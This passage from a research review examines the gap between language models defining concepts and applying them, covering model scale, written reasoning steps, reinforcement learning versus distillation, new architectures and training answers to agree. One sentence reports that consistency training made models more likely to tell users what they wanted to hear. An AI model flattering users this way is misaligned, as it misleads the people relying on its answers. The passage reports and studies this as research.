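Their measurements on language models agree with this account. In the model with 20 million weights, updates from ordinary text often happened to push in the same direction as updates for the rare task, which added noise. In the model with 1 billion weights, the two directions were almost unrelated. The models also learned less from the same number of examples when the researchers presented them in occasional bursts instead of spreading them out.

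Memorisation is therefore useful, because a model that remembers a few scattered examples for longer has a better chance of finding the rule they share. This also suggests that a small model might learn accismus if its developers trained it on more examples, which Huang and colleagues think may be more efficient than building a larger model. They did not test models of commercial size, and their tasks had no verbal definition to recite.

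None of these studies compares different sizes of the same model on both defining concepts and applying them. The benchmark by Mancoridis and colleagues can't provide this comparison, because it included only one size of each model.

### How written steps can connect a definition to its use

A model that answers a question x immediately selects its answer y according to P(y | x). If it first writes some steps r, it selects the answer according to:

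P(y | x, r)

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes each output of a reasoning model as depending on the question, the earlier outputs and the earlier reasoning.

A model completing an ABAB poem might first write that the third line must rhyme with the first, that the first line ends in "out", and that "soft" therefore won't work but "shout" will. Once the definition is in the text, the model can use it as if the user had supplied it. Experiments on the reversal curse showed that models can often use a statement in their prompt more flexibly than one they learned in training. Writing out the reasoning also lets the model judge a word before choosing it, whereas GPT-4o recognised that "soft" was wrong only after it had completed the poem.

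Such a model may only be consulting its definition, but people also work through unfamiliar concepts on paper, and their knowledge is still coordinated. Whether the written definition reliably controls the answer matters more than whether the model needs to consult it.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that reminding a model about mental states can greatly improve how well it applies theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. After short stories, Llama 3.1 8B identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored about 50%, so the model must have been biased towards the wrong one. With the reminder added to the prompt, it predicted the behaviour correctly 63.2% of the time.

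In all three models tested, this reminder improved overall results on these stories more than an instruction to reason step by step did. With only the general instruction, the model has to find the relevant information itself, and it may write several sensible steps without mentioning what the character knows.

Models can also state a relevant fact in their reasoning and then fail to use it in their answer. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) had models play characters who could not know certain things, for example because other people had discussed them in a foreign language. In one case, GLM-4.7-Flash noted in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language its character didn't understand, but the character's reply still revealed where a wallet was. This model revealed such information more often with reasoning on than with it off. Across seven models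 with downloadable weights, reasoning made almost no difference when the barrier was a foreign language. It helped somewhat when the character was out of earshot, but nearly all of that improvement came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning most clearly helps models retrieve what they have stored. In the Wikipedia study by Calderon and colleagues, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts they had not stored, the figure was at most 20%. Reasoning also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. The models' answers became more consistent across attempts, so they weren't just producing more varied guesses. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) also found that most models answered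 factual questions more accurately with reasoning on, though some gave more false answers because they declined fewer questions.

The results are much less favourable when a model has to apply what it knows. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models generally did no better on theory-of-mind questions than their counterparts without reasoning. Some of them improved greatly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the format caused part of the difficulty. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much weight models give to different sources. Valid and impossible statistics influenced three Claude models and Qwen3 32B about equally, whether reasoning was on or off.

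Reasoning may even move a model closer to a definition and further from ordinary use. If a host says that some guests have left, people usually infer that others are still there, although "some" is logically compatible with "all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) varied how much models could reason while keeping their weights the same. With more reasoning, most of the models read "some", "or" or both more literally. The literal reading is correct in a logic exercise but misleading in most conversations. Similarly, a model that begins by writing down the five-seven-five rule might not count an English translation of a Japanese haiku as a haiku, though most readers would.

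The most direct test would be to give one model the tasks of Mancoridis and colleagues twice, with and without reasoning. No one seems to have published this comparison. The closest pair in the Mancoridis study is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model. R1 was somewhat better at classifying examples but clearly worse at editing them. The two models also differ in their later training, so reasoning may not have caused either difference.

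Longer reasoning isn't always more consistent either. Hägele and colleagues compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more erratic. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and errors became slightly less erratic for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A model may reason for longer because it has run into trouble, so the first result doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes errors more erratic.

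Combining separate attempts had a clearer effect. Averaging E sets of answers from OpenAI's o4-mini made variance fall in proportion to 1/E but did not change bias. Averaging could therefore remove occasional slips, but it would not correct a consistent error, such as always giving a haiku's second line eight syllables.

### What training for reasoning adds

Training a model to reason could teach it new methods or teach it when to use methods it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, investigated this with nine pairs of models. Each pair was a base model, which had mainly learned to predict text, and a reasoning model built from it.

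They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 types of move, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction that steered the base model towards the same move. The base model then solved mathematics problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which move to steer towards. The researchers measured success by the share of the accuracy gap that steering closed:

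recovery = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base)

The table gives accuracy on one set of mathematics problems for four of the pairs. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful answers, while distillation trains it to imitate another model's written reasoning.

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
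| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning but only 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while distillation changes the moves themselves. They acknowledge that their method might be worse at finding the right steering directions for distilled models.

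For the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected only about 5–12% of the tokens. Choosing the type of move at random reduced recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base model worse. The timing and type of move therefore mattered. But the researchers trained the directions to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the directions may have added some ability the base model lacked.

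These results fit Queloz and Beckmann's distinction between how good a model's mechanisms are and how firmly they control its output. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have improved that control. If the same holds for concepts, a habit of checking could make a model apply a definition it already knows. But Venhoff and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a reward can depend on a single correct answer. It is harder to reward a model for correctly judging whether a Reddit post shows naive cynicism.

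### Different designs and kinds of data

A different architecture might let a model coordinate its knowledge internally, without first writing down a definition. In 2024, Meta presented the Large Concept Model, which predicts sentences instead of tokens. One component turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the main model predicts the next list, and another component turns that list back into text. A "concept" in this system is roughly the meaning of a whole sentence, so the model could predict the sentence that defines a haiku without being any better at recognising one. Meta tested it mainly on summarising and expanding texts, and those tests don't show whether this design closes the gap.

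The more recent *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) draws on psychological research into situation models, the mental representations readers form of the events in a text. Other designs keep their reasoning in internal states. A looped transformer, for example, passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* proves results about which problems such designs can solve in principle, but these don't show whether a trained model would use the same knowledge to define a concept and to apply it.

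Most of the controlled evidence on model design concerns the reversal curse, and the remedies that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested probably taught models each direction separately. A higher score after a design change is therefore weak evidence that a model's concepts are more integrated.

Training on pictures should help with some concepts more than others. It could teach a model what a coconut looks like, but probably not much about Pareto optimality. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on sensory ratings and GPT-4o's better scores on PhysiCo's grids presented as pictures don't isolate the effect of this training. To do that, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them with pictures, and give both the same definitions and tasks. These studies didn't, so they provide no controlled evidence that training on pictures closes the gap between defining and using a concept.

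### Training a model's answers to agree

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. A model can therefore learn to define a haiku from one text and to write one from another, without any penalty if the two conflict. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should also train on the relations between answers. In one version of their proposal, training maximises:

L + λ × (average of φ)

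L is the usual measure of success on individual answers. φ is higher when related answers agree, and λ sets the weight given to that agreement. For concepts, φ could compare a model's definition of a haiku with the haiku it writes.

The usual measure has to stay in the formula because a model could otherwise achieve agreement by changing its definition to fit its bad poems. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Their paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test whether such training produces integrated concepts.

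*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* tests a narrower version, which trains a model to produce answers in line with its own judgments. One difficulty is that some correct answers are much more common than others. A model may accept both helium and oganesson as noble gases but almost always name helium, and there is no contradiction in that. The researchers correct for this by also asking the model for a *wrong* answer. Let v be the probability that the model judges an answer correct, g the probability that it gives this answer when asked for a correct one, and g′ the probability that it gives it when asked for an incorrect one. Under some simplifying assumptions, a consistent model satisfies:

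log(v / (1 − v)) = log g − log g′

A word's familiarity raises both g and g′, so its effect roughly cancels out. The researchers also tried a simpler correction, which replaces g′ with the word's probability when no question is given.

In one test, the researchers trained models on some categories and had them give examples of ten others. The table shows how often a model scored a correct example higher than an incorrect one, and how closely these scores followed the model's own judgments. All scores include a correction for familiarity, and the last row shows the new method with the simpler correction.

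| Training | Gemma 2 9B: correct ranking | Gemma 2 9B: correlation | Qwen3.5 9B: correct ranking | Qwen3.5 9B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 0.48 | 73.5% | 0.43 |
| Labelled answers only | 88.1% | 0.64 | 82.6% | 0.49 |
| RankAlign | 91.6% | 0.75 | 88.2% | 0.70 |
| New method | 92.5% | 0.74 | 87.3% | 0.69 |

Much of the original mismatch came from familiarity. Before this training, the Gemma model ranked only 66.9% of the pairs correctly without the correction for familiarity. Training improved agreement on categories not used in training, without making the models' judgments less accurate. Labelled answers alone produced more than half of the improvement in ranking, so training for agreement was not the only cause. The new method did about as well as the earlier RankAlign on these categories, but better in most of the tests on code and on following instructions.

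The researchers scored the models on fixed lists of answers. They did not show that the models then gave better examples of their own, and they did not ask the models to define the categories.
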